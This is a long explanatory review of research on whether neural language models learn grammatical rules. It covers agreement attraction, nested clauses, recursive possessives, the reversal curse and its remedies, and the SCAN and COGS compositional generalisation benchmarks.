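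The training data may determine whether a model matches a verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that centre-embedded sentences, which have one clause in the middle of another, made a language model more likely to adopt rules based on sentence structure. In simpler sentences, a model can link a verb to its subject just by learning which words occur side by side.

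### Errors that form early and persist

Some errors last much longer. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly on BLiMP, a collection of 67 types of sentence pair. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a similar ungrammatical one. For each type, they measured which kind of sentence the model assigned higher probability to on average, early and late in training.

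Of the 67 sentence types, the model favoured the grammatical sentences from early on in 34 and came to favour them later in 9. In the other 24, it favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and later on. One of these 24 was agreement across a relative clause, as in "The boys who admire the teacher smile", where "teacher smiles" would look correct by itself. The model favoured the right verb after phrases like "the niece of the senators", but only by a very small margin.

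Manna and colleagues propose that misleading word pairs push a model towards the wrong answer while it is still learning mainly from adjacent words, and that later training is too weak to undo this. They considered 14 of the 24 types with lasting errors suitable for testing the idea, and judged that 12 of the 14 fitted it. But they made these judgements by inspecting the sentences, and had not yet calculated what a model based on word pairs would predict.

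Their OPT model was also weak. It scored lower overall than a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the previous four, so more training might have removed many of its errors. But attractors inside relative clauses also cause errors in stronger models, as the *FreqBLiMP* tests showed.

### The dispute over nested clauses

"The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" contains one subject–verb pair inside another. A reader has to remember that "keys" is plural until reaching "are", and meanwhile that "man" is singular until reaching "holds".

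In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) expected LSTMs to fail on such sentences because they had found that only a few units carried a subject's number past other nouns. In 20 Italian networks with 1,300 units each, switching off two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy to chance when a singular noun followed a plural subject. Other units also encoded number, but each new noun overwrote it. Such a network can retain the number of "keys" or of "man" over a distance, but not both, so the researchers predicted errors on the inner verb, "holds", even though "are" is further from its subject.

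The Italian network chose the right outer verb most of the time, but when the two subjects differed in number, it usually got the inner verb wrong. Sixty-one Italian-speaking students then read sentences of the same kinds, one word at a time, and reported any errors they noticed. The students also did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one, but in the hardest case they stayed slightly above chance, while the network fell below it. Pure guessing would produce a margin like the students' about 3 per cent of the time.

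*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test in English on four sizes of GPT-2. The largest made almost no errors on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". But with three more words after "man", all four models fell below chance on the inner verb ("holds") in one condition, with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red".

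A score below chance means something biased the models towards the wrong verb. In this condition, both of the other nouns are plural, and the plural is the more common form of most English verbs. When the verb's subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular, as in "The key that the men near the cabinet hold is red", the GPT-2 models did not fall below chance. Agreement with the nearest noun therefore can't fully explain the errors, and a bias towards plural verbs probably contributed.

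Andrew Lampinen replied that people and networks had been tested under different conditions. The students had received instructions, 40 practice sentences in each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer, whereas the networks had received no examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a large Transformer, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than the students even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, they performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

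The Italian study tested people and the network in the same language, on the same kinds of sentence. Lakretz and colleagues also argue that the network had enough experience, since its 80 million words of training text exceed what children hear in their first three years, and long nested sentences are rare for both. They did not control for practice on the task. The GPT-2 study is a weaker comparison with people because it tested models in English and took its human results from the Italian experiment.

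Lampinen's comparison controls for practice but not for experience of language, as Chinchilla was trained on far more text than any person reads. Size alone does not seem to explain its success, since Millière notes that GPT-3, another very large model, did no better than chance in the same condition without examples. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so Chinchilla must already have been able to do most of what the task required. But the examples may have led it to use a procedure it would not otherwise have used, so its success does not show that it applies the rule by default. Lampinen's test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do, while the original test is better evidence of what it does without examples.

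Linguists usually say that people who have trouble with nested clauses know the rule but lack the working memory to keep track of everything it requires. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this explanation does not excuse current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change their behaviour.

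Models that reason in writing before they answer provide some evidence against this. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested comprehension of sentences with one to six nested clauses. Some were plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and others were not, like one in which a mailman seats a waiter. The easiest questions asked what somebody did or who did something to whom. With six nested clauses and without written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.9 per cent of these correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0 per cent for implausible ones. With written reasoning, it scored 94.6 and 91.9 per cent.

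Extra computation therefore removed most of the model's dependence on plausible meanings, at least for simple questions. The model still scored only about 60 per cent on questions about chains of cause and effect. The plausible and implausible sentences also used different nouns and verbs, so meaning may not account for the whole gap between them. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested people, but with one sentence per condition and three people per sentence, too few for a useful comparison.

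*Large Linguistic Models* (2023), since extended to newer models, also reports that models often succeed on complex centre-embedded sentences. When researchers asked models to draw sentence structure as trees, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, scored between 0.63 and 0.93, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored about 0.31. None of these comprehension and analysis tasks requires a model to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so they are more relevant to the memory argument than to agreement.

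### Do models make the same errors as people?

Attractors affect human readers too, so a model that never made an agreement error would have learned the rule but would be a poor model of human reading. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares eleven Transformers with reading times from earlier experiments. For each verb, it calculates the model's surprisal (−log₂ *p*), a prediction error that rises by one bit each time the verb's probability *p* halves. People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal.

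The first test used prepositional phrases, as in "The slogan on the posters were designed". People read the incorrect "were" faster in this sentence than in "The slogan on the poster were designed", as if "posters" had made the plural verb more acceptable. Readers show no such effect when the verb is correct or the subject is plural. All eleven models reproduced the main effect. The plural noun lowered the surprisal of "were" by about 2.4 bits, making it roughly five times as probable. Most of the models also showed a smaller effect with plural subjects, which the reading experiments had not found.

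In object relative clauses, such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", the competing noun comes before the subject of the inner verb. People show the same pattern as with prepositional phrases, but none of the models reproduced all of it. Most gave the incorrect "want" a higher probability after "The marines who the officer" than after "The marine who the officer". But ten of the eleven also gave the correct "want" a higher probability after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". Attraction to the plural "marines" would produce the opposite difference. Larger models did not match people any better, and the two Gemma 3 models, among the newest tested, matched them least.

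This method compares responses to the same word in the same sentence and does not ask the model for a judgement, so it largely avoids the problem of unequal instructions. But it does not isolate the effect of the relative clause, because the sentences with prepositional phrases all used "was" or "were", while those with relative clauses used verbs like "wants", which are harder to predict. The human-like results are also hard to interpret. People's writing contains attraction errors, and von der Malsburg and Padó point out that the models may simply have learned to imitate them.

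### Agreement in unnatural sentences

Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, asked whether a network would learn agreement only in sentences structured like human language. They retrained the LSTM design of Gulordava and colleagues on altered versions of English Wikipedia. In each version they inserted a marker at a random point in every sentence and changed what followed:

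- They reversed the remaining words, so that "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog", the marker, and then "apples likes barks".
- They repeated one randomly chosen word 23 times before the sentence continued.
- They replaced each remaining word with a different one, using the same substitutions throughout.

The network's accuracy on agreement was 79.3 per cent both in ordinary English and with reversal, 73.2 per cent with repetition and 75.6 per cent with replaced words. None of the differences was statistically significant. In the repetition test, the wrong form of the verb appeared 23 times before the right one, as in "The dog", the marker, "bark" 23 times, and then "barks". The network could therefore keep track of a subject's number past a long run of misleading words.

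People find some patterns that don't occur in natural languages much harder to learn. In earlier experiments, human learners failed to master an invented rule that depended on counting words. The LSTM had no comparable preference for natural structures and learned other regularities just as readily when the training data contained them. Its success in ordinary English therefore does not show that it had a bias towards the grammatical rule before training.

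Mitchell and Bowers then examined whether agreement in different sentences depended on the same weights. For each sentence, they calculated how a tiny change to each weight would alter the network's preference for a singular over a plural verb. They compared these effects between sentences on a scale where 1 means the two sentences depend on the weights in the same way and 0 means they have nothing in common. Different verbs after the same words, such as "barks" and "eats" after "the dog", typically scored about 0.35, and different verbs in different sentences scored close to 0. But an ordinary sentence and its partly reversed version scored about 0.7 when the verb was the same.

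They concluded that the network had no single mechanism for agreement. Their method could miss a mechanism that occupies only a small part of the network, because it measures the effect of tiny changes across all the weights. Lakretz and colleagues found such a mechanism in a few units, and switching these off disrupted agreement across many different sentences. But those units handled only agreement over a distance, while others handled subjects next to their verbs. Both analyses suggest that an LSTM uses several mechanisms for what grammar treats as one rule, and that errors appear in sentences that none of them can handle, such as those that require the network to remember two grammatical numbers at once.

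## Can networks work out possessives such as "Ann's child's friend", and answer the reverse question?

To work out who "Ann's child's friend" is, a listener first finds Ann's child and then that child's friend. The same rule works for any longer chain, such as "Ann's child's friend's parent", because each relation noun applies to whoever the words before it refer to. Linguists call these phrases recursive because one possessive phrase can contain another. For agreement, a network only has to choose between two verb forms, but for a chain of possessives it has to combine the meanings of several words in the right order.

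### A world of four people

Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, tested networks on such phrases in a made-up world of four people, each with exactly one child, one parent, one friend and one enemy. This is one example:

| | Child | Parent | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Dick | Bill | Dick | George |
| Bill | Ann | George | George | Dick |
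| Dick | George | Ann | Ann | Bill |
| George | Bill | Dick | Bill | Ann |

Everyone in the family tree is their own great-great-grandparent, which is impossible but doesn't affect the task. Ann's child is Dick and Dick's friend is Ann, so "Ann's child's friend" is Ann. Swapping the two nouns changes the answer. Ann's friend is also Dick, and Dick's child is George, so "Ann's friend's child" is George.

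The network read a phrase and chose one of the four people, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Paperno generated a new world for each run, so knowledge of real families could not help. The training data always contained the four names and all 16 phrases with one relation noun, such as "Ann's child", because the network had no other way to learn who was whose child. The data also contained most of the longer phrases up to some maximum length, and the test used unseen phrases of that length. Some networks learned a language in which the name came first, as in "Ann's child's friend", and others learned one in which it came last, as in "the friend of the child of Ann".

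### Name first or name last

*On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models* (Paperno, 2022), the final version of the study, averages each result over ten runs. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in per cent. The bottom row comes from a calculation explained below, not from the study.

| Relation nouns in the phrase | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first, gradual training | 90 | 90 | 76 | 93 | 90 |
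| Name first, all lengths at once | 23 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Name last, gradual training | 2 | 29 | 12 | 23 | 10 |
| Shortcut for name last (calculated) | 0 | 38 | 19 | 28 | 23 |

In gradual training, the network began with the names alone and received phrases one noun longer after every ten passes through the data. Without this curriculum, the LSTM did no better than guessing, even when the name came first. The pace mattered too. When all the longer phrases were introduced together after 20 passes, accuracy was 95 per cent for two relation nouns but only 33 per cent for six. A slower schedule also hurt the LSTM, while the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, did almost perfectly with it. The 2018 paper reported a perfect LSTM score at every length for phrases with the name first, and the later averages are somewhat lower. For phrases with the name last, both versions report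 failure.

Paperno looked at the mistakes on these phrases and found that the networks tended to use only the end of the phrase. They gave the same answer for "the enemy of Ann", "the friend of the enemy of Ann" and "the child of the enemy of Ann". This shortcut always fails on phrases with two relation nouns, because nobody in the world above is their own friend, enemy, parent or child, so the extra relation always changes the answer. With three, it succeeds whenever the two ignored relations lead back to the same person, as in "the friend of the friend of the enemy of Ann", which happens in 6 cases out of 16, or 38 per cent. The bottom row of the table extends the calculation to longer phrases. The LSTM's scores are mostly lower but rise and fall in the same pattern, which suggests that scores near 25 per cent came more from a consistent mistake than from guessing.

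Word order matters because these networks read from left to right. While reading "Ann's child's friend", a network only has to keep track of one person at a time, first Ann, then Dick, then Ann again. It needs four internal states, one for each person, and 16 transitions between them, such as from Ann to Dick on reading "'s child". The 16 shortest phrases contain exactly these transitions. A network that has learned them can follow a chain of any length, so it has in effect learned the rule for this language.

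A network reading "the friend of the child of Ann" from left to right has no person to keep track of until the last word, so it has to store the combination "friend of the child of" and apply it when the name arrives. Paperno points out that there are 4⁴ = 256 ways of assigning one of four people to each of four people, so a network might need 256 states instead of 4. But in a world like the one above, chains of relations can produce only eight different assignments, so the number of states is unlikely to be the whole problem. Feedback may matter more, because when the name comes first, every beginning of the chain is itself a phrase the network has practised answering, whereas "the friend of the child of" never has an answer of its own.

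English speakers understand both word orders, so a network that handles only one has learned something narrower than the rule for possession. But Paperno mentions a possible human parallel in children learning Hebrew, some of whom say "Yael sefer" ("Yael's book") although Hebrew puts the owner last.

### Can a network do it without seeing an example?

To work out "Ann's child's friend", a learner only needs to know who Ann's child is and who that person's friend is. Paperno therefore also trained networks on only names and one-noun phrases such as "Ann's child". Since "Ann's child" and "Dick" refer to the same person, a network might reach the same internal state after reading either, and "'s friend" would then change that state in the same way. Researchers call success on the longer phrases zero-shot because the training data contain no examples of them.

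In the 2018 study, 995 of 1,000 LSTMs with different random seeds scored zero on this test, and the other five got only one or two phrases right. Guessing would score much higher, which again suggests a consistent mistake. In a world like the one above, a network that skips either of the two relation nouns is always wrong.

The 2022 article repeats the test with ten runs of each design. The LSTM again scored zero, but the GRU averaged 69 per cent, with three perfect runs, and a simple recurrent network without gates averaged 75 per cent. Both averages are far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although Paperno describes these results as similar to the LSTM's. The total failure therefore seems specific to LSTMs trained in this way, and other recurrent networks can often combine two relations without having seen an example.

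LSTMs did learn to interpret possessives once they had enough examples. With a fifth of the 64 phrases containing two relation nouns in its training data, the LSTM got 61 per cent of the held-out ones right, and with four-fifths it got 98 per cent. LSTMs trained on phrases with up to two relation nouns then scored 99 per cent on phrases with three and 77 per cent on phrases with six. People may need some examples as well. Pirahã, a language of Brazil, has an equivalent of "Bill's son" but none of "Bill's son's friend", so a child cannot assume that possessives form chains. Paperno planned to run the experiment with people but had not done so.

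### The reversal curse

In Paperno's experiments, the training data always gave both directions of a family relation. A network trained on "Ann's child is Dick" was also trained on "Dick's parent is Ann", so it never had to infer one from the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether large language models can infer the reverse of facts they learned in training.

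GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had already named all of these parents when given the child, so it failed to reverse about two-thirds of the facts it could state in the original direction.

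This test cannot show what caused the failures, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without that training showed the same gap. For a controlled test, Berglund and colleagues invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and trained GPT-3 further on them. They gave 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases.

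When the description had come first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name had come first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. In the reverse direction, it did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, adding more data and including other facts in both orders as examples made no difference.

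Berglund and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but they know of no human failure as complete as this. The failure also differs from the lack of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe the same relationship. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with pairs such as "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", which are different claims, so a person may believe one without the other.

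### Why training in one direction leaves the other unlearned

Training a model to predict each next word in "Alice's husband is Bob" makes it better at predicting "Bob" after "Alice's husband is". The reverse question requires it to predict "Alice" after "Bob's wife is", which the sentence doesn't train it to do.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple Transformer trained on one direction of a relation learns nothing useful about the reverse. Let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be wives and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ their husbands, with *n* at least 2. Each training question gives a wife *a*ᵢ and the word "husband", and the answer is *b*ᵢ. Each test question gives a husband *b*ᵢ and the word "wife", and the answer is *a*ᵢ.

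The Transformer has one layer, and its attention always gives equal weight to the two items in a question. All it can learn is therefore a grid of numbers *W*, where *W*(*x*, *y*) is the support that item *y* in the question gives to answer *x*. For a question made up of person *s* and relation *r*, the score of answer *x* is

score(*x* | *s*, *r*) = ½ *W*(*x*, *s*) + ½ *W*(*x*, *r*)

The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one, so it has to be positive for the model to prefer the correct answer. The theorem says that after training on the husband questions alone, for every husband *b*ᵢ and every wrong wife *a*ⱼ,

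score(*a*ᵢ | *b*ᵢ, wife) − score(*a*ⱼ | *b*ᵢ, wife) = 0

When asked for Bob's wife, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife.

The proof relies on an earlier result that gradient descent, in a network like this, tends towards the smallest grid, by a certain measure of size, that answers all the training questions by a fixed margin. To answer "Alice's husband", the grid needs a large *W*(Bob, Alice). To answer "Bob's wife", it would need *W*(Alice, Bob) to be larger than *W*(Carol, Bob). But Bob never appears in a training question, so raising *W*(Alice, Bob) would make the grid bigger without improving the answer to any training question.

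The theorem describes the limit of long training and assumes that the smallest grid is unique. It does not prove that real language models must fail, because they have many layers and their attention changes during training. But it shows that the failure can occur even when a model's vectors already encode the two relations as opposites, since Ma and colleagues represent "wife" by the negative of the vector for "husband".

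### Word order or the meaning of "son"?

A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it has not learned how "father" and "son" are related, or because it cannot retrieve A when given B. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed questions that separate these two causes. Suppose the training text contains "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A". To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model must have learned that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from A to B, as in the training sentence. To answer "Who is the father of B?", it can use the same relation as the training sentence but must go from B to A.

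The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on text about invented people. The text gave facts about the people in the test in only one direction, while thousands of other examples gave both. With 2,000 such two-way examples, the models at their best answered more than 95 per cent of questions like "Who is the son of A?" correctly. They never got more than about half of the questions like "Who is the father of B?" right, although the text stated the answers outright. The models were better at inferring a fact in the familiar order than at repeating a stated fact in the opposite order.

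Other results also suggest that the gap comes from word order, not from a failure to learn inverse relations. The gap between the two orders was just as large for "friend", which is its own inverse, so the model did not have to connect two different words. For facts about jobs, the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and the gap almost disappeared. It also disappeared in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of predicting from left to right. Zhu and colleagues report most results from a single run, used sentences built from templates, and had not fully worked out how to train the diffusion model. Even so, the comparison between questions is hard to explain if the models had not learned inverse relations.

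Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, show that left-to-right training does not always lead to the reversal curse. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained 27 models on all the facts about half of the families. For the other half, they left out who was whose father or mother, so the models had to work this out from the facts about sons and daughters. The models differed in random seed and in weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. The models with little weight decay all did badly on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models answered almost every question correctly, while others with the same setting but a different seed still failed.

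This task was easier than reversing facts about celebrities because the question included the family's shared surname, which narrowed the answer to ten people. A model using only the surname and the relation would be right about a third of the time, and one failed model that Kim and colleagues studied closely scored under 40 per cent. But the surname cannot explain scores near 100 per cent. Models that learned the same facts equally well can evidently differ in whether they can reverse them.

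### Do the remedies store one fact or two?

The simplest remedy is to train a model on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this without writing new sentences. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed facts than ordinary models trained with the same computing power.

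Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task, while Llama, which predicts from left to right, scored zero. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Filling in blanks helps because any part of a sentence can be the answer. If training hides "Tom Cruise" in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model has to work out the son from the mother. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this is not yet the reverse question, because the blank comes before the mother's name in training and after it in the question. They analysed a one-layer model in which the support that a visible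 word *B* gives to a hidden word *A* is

α × *Y*(*A*, *B*)

The attention weight α depends on where the two words are, but the learned number *Y*(*A*, *B*) does not. So what the model learns with the blank on the left can help when the blank is on the right, as long as it still attends to *B*.

In this account, *Y*(*A*, *B*) and *Y*(*B*, *A*) are still separate numbers. Training that hides each name in turn can raise both, so a model could answer in both directions without connecting them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence of this in trained models. They used BERT and a version of the left-to-right model Gemma that reads a sentence with blanks and then predicts the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, BERT reversed 86.4 per cent of the held-out facts and Gemma 45.0 per cent. When training never hid the name that the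 reverse question would ask for, both scored zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. If a model stored a single fact that it could use in either direction, the two patterns of activity should resemble each other more than those for unrelated facts do. In both models, the two patterns remained far apart. The models might still have a standard way of getting from a fact to its reverse, so the researchers subtracted one pattern from the other and trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference. The classifier could not distinguish this difference from the difference between a fact and certain other facts, which in Gemma included unrelated ones. It could only detect linear patterns, so a more complicated connection remains possible.

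In their successful models, Kim and colleagues could instead describe each relation by a grid of numbers *M* and score a pair of people, represented by vectors *s* and *o*, as *s*ᵀ*Mo*. Swapping the rows and columns of *M* gave the inverse relation, since *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*. In the middle layers, this description picked out the right person more than 95 per cent of the time, while a model that had failed to reverse the facts showed no such structure. When the researchers edited a fact in a successful model, its reverse changed too. So a network can store a relationship in a form that works in both directions, but the popular remedies do not seem to produce that form.

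Ma and colleagues tried to fix the problem without reversing any sentences. They proved that their one-layer Transformer gives the correct wife a positive margin if the training data also contain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The smallest grid that fits both these statements and the marriages has to connect Bob back to Alice, even though the added statements contain no information about who is married to whom.

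The trick worked less well in a real language model, a version of Llama with about a billion weights. Statements of this kind did not help until the researchers changed them to "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each marriage six times. Accuracy on the reverse question then rose from near zero to about 50 per cent. It was close to 100 per cent when the "names" were single-token numbers and 10 per cent when each name was three tokens long. The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob was Bob.

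### Recalling a fact and reading it in the prompt

All these failures concern facts that a model must recall from training. When Berglund and colleagues put an invented fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3, even in its smallest version, reversed it 97 to 100 per cent of the time. When the fact is in the prompt, attention can connect the two names directly, so the weights don't need to store an association from one to the other.

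Models also have to learn to reverse a relationship stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 ranks a wrong name above the right one when it has to reverse a father–son relationship. Zhu and colleagues found that the small version of GPT-2 correctly completed 6 per cent of prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". After further training on 50,000 examples of family relations, it correctly completed 99 per cent of prompts with names it had never seen.

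As the number of training examples grew, the models trained from scratch became much better at applying "father" and "son" to new people in the prompt, but worse at recalling a fact and inferring its inverse. With 200,000 examples, they correctly answered fewer than 5 per cent of the questions that required both steps. Deeper models recovered much of this loss, so the shallower ones had probably learned the rule but lacked the capacity to store all the individual facts.

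Newer models have a much smaller problem with real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact in its original context and then asked about it in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reverse questions about facts that passed this check. All but one of the other models also did worse on reverse questions. Web text often states a well-known fact in both orders, so these scores do not show how well the models would reverse a fact they had seen in only one order.

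The gap vanished when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, the result is also compatible with storage in one direction only, because a multiple-choice question contains the answer. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is among the options, it can use the association from Oasis to the club, which is the direction it learned.

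Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) studied how reasoning helps when a model has seen a fact in only one order. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them, rewarding correct answers. It learned to answer many reverse questions when other facts gave it an indirect way to find the answer, and it could also do this for facts not used in the reasoning training.

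When the model could answer only by reversing a fact it had learned, it proposed a name, recalled facts about that person, and checked whether they matched the question. This brought its accuracy well above chance, but it made mistakes in checking and remained far less accurate than a model with the facts in its prompt. The method also works only if the model proposes the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues first had to train it to produce the invented names at random, because otherwise it might never have proposed them.

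## What do the main tests of compositional generalisation ask, and how did networks first score?

When GPT-4 failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, nobody outside OpenAI could check which facts its training text had contained, or in which order. Purpose-built tests avoid this problem because researchers write a small grammar, use a program to generate examples from it, and usually train networks on those examples alone. They therefore know exactly which combinations a network has seen, and can test it on combinations they left out of the training set. This division into training and test examples is called a split. Most of the tests use exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs that are right in every symbol.

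The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2023. Newer models have scored far higher than the first networks on several of them, but most later arguments about whether networks learn rules start from the original results.

### New commands from familiar words

SCAN, the miniature command language, has only 13 words. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, defined them so that every command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Left" after an action means turning left before doing it. "Opposite left" means turning left twice first, and "around left" means doing the action four times, with a left turn before each. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins two phrases, while "after" joins them in reverse order. So "jump opposite left after walk around left" becomes

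LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

The grammar produces 34 phrases such as "jump" and "walk around left". Each can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² = 20,808 commands, for a total of 20,910. Almost every command is therefore a pair of phrases from a list of 102, so a random test contains little that is new.

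Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs with and without attention. On the random split, the best one got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. A network trained on 4 per cent of the commands, or roughly 840, got about 93 per cent of the others right, but accuracy was only about 5 per cent when it was trained on 1 per cent of them.

The length split was much harder. The training set contained every command that needs up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 per cent. Lake and Baroni examined a slightly weaker one and found that all its correct answers were to commands of eight or nine words, the same lengths that had produced the longest action sequences in training. It got "jump around left thrice" wrong, which needs 24 actions but has only four words.

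### Why "turn left" was easier than "jump"

Two further splits test whether a network can use a command in longer commands when it was trained on that command only by itself. The "jump" split keeps all 7,706 longer commands with "jump" for the test, and the "turn left" split does the same with the 1,208 longer commands with "turn left". Lake and Baroni made the isolated command about a tenth of the training examples, so the network trained on it many times.

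The two splits are equally easy for somebody who knows the rules, but the networks' best score was 90.3 per cent on "turn left" and only 1.2 per cent on "jump". The network that did best across all the experiments scored 0.08 per cent on "jump", which is about six commands. In a typical run it got two right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a plain "jump", the only form in which it had been trained on that word.

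The training outputs explain this, because they include LTURN in combination with other actions but never JUMP. "Walk left" means LTURN WALK, so a network that never sees "turn left" inside a longer command still produces LTURN thousands of times in training, before and after other actions. It also produces two in a row, because "walk opposite left" means LTURN LTURN WALK. JUMP occurs in only one training example, where it is the only action.

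The network's internal states fit this account. Lake and Baroni compared the states it reached after reading different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

One isolated example is weak evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3 per cent with 8 added commands, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should need only one or two examples to apply it to "jump". The network instead improved gradually, much as BERT needed 10 to 100 examples before it used a new verb's number reliably.

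In a typical run, the network made 45 errors on "turn left", all on commands that joined another phrase to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command but not the second. A network can therefore score above 90 per cent on a split designed to test a rule and still fail on variants that are simpler than the examples it gets right.

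A small translation experiment suggests that the problem also occurs outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate short English sentences into French, and included 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste", in the training data. They then tested it on eight variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

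### From commands to the meanings of sentences

SCAN commands have no subjects, objects or passives, so they cover very little of what people do with grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger grammar, whose sentence types account for 70 to 80 per cent of the sentences in five collections of English text. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is

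`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number is the position of a word, counting from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The asterisk stands for "the". The agent is whoever acts, and the theme is whatever the action affects.

"Hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, as the subject. At test time it becomes an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog":

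`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

This is a lexical case, because the training set contains thousands of other objects.

One of the structural cases moves a prepositional phrase from the object ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") to the subject ("The cake on the table burned"). The network has to recognise that the cake burned, although "table" is closer to the verb.

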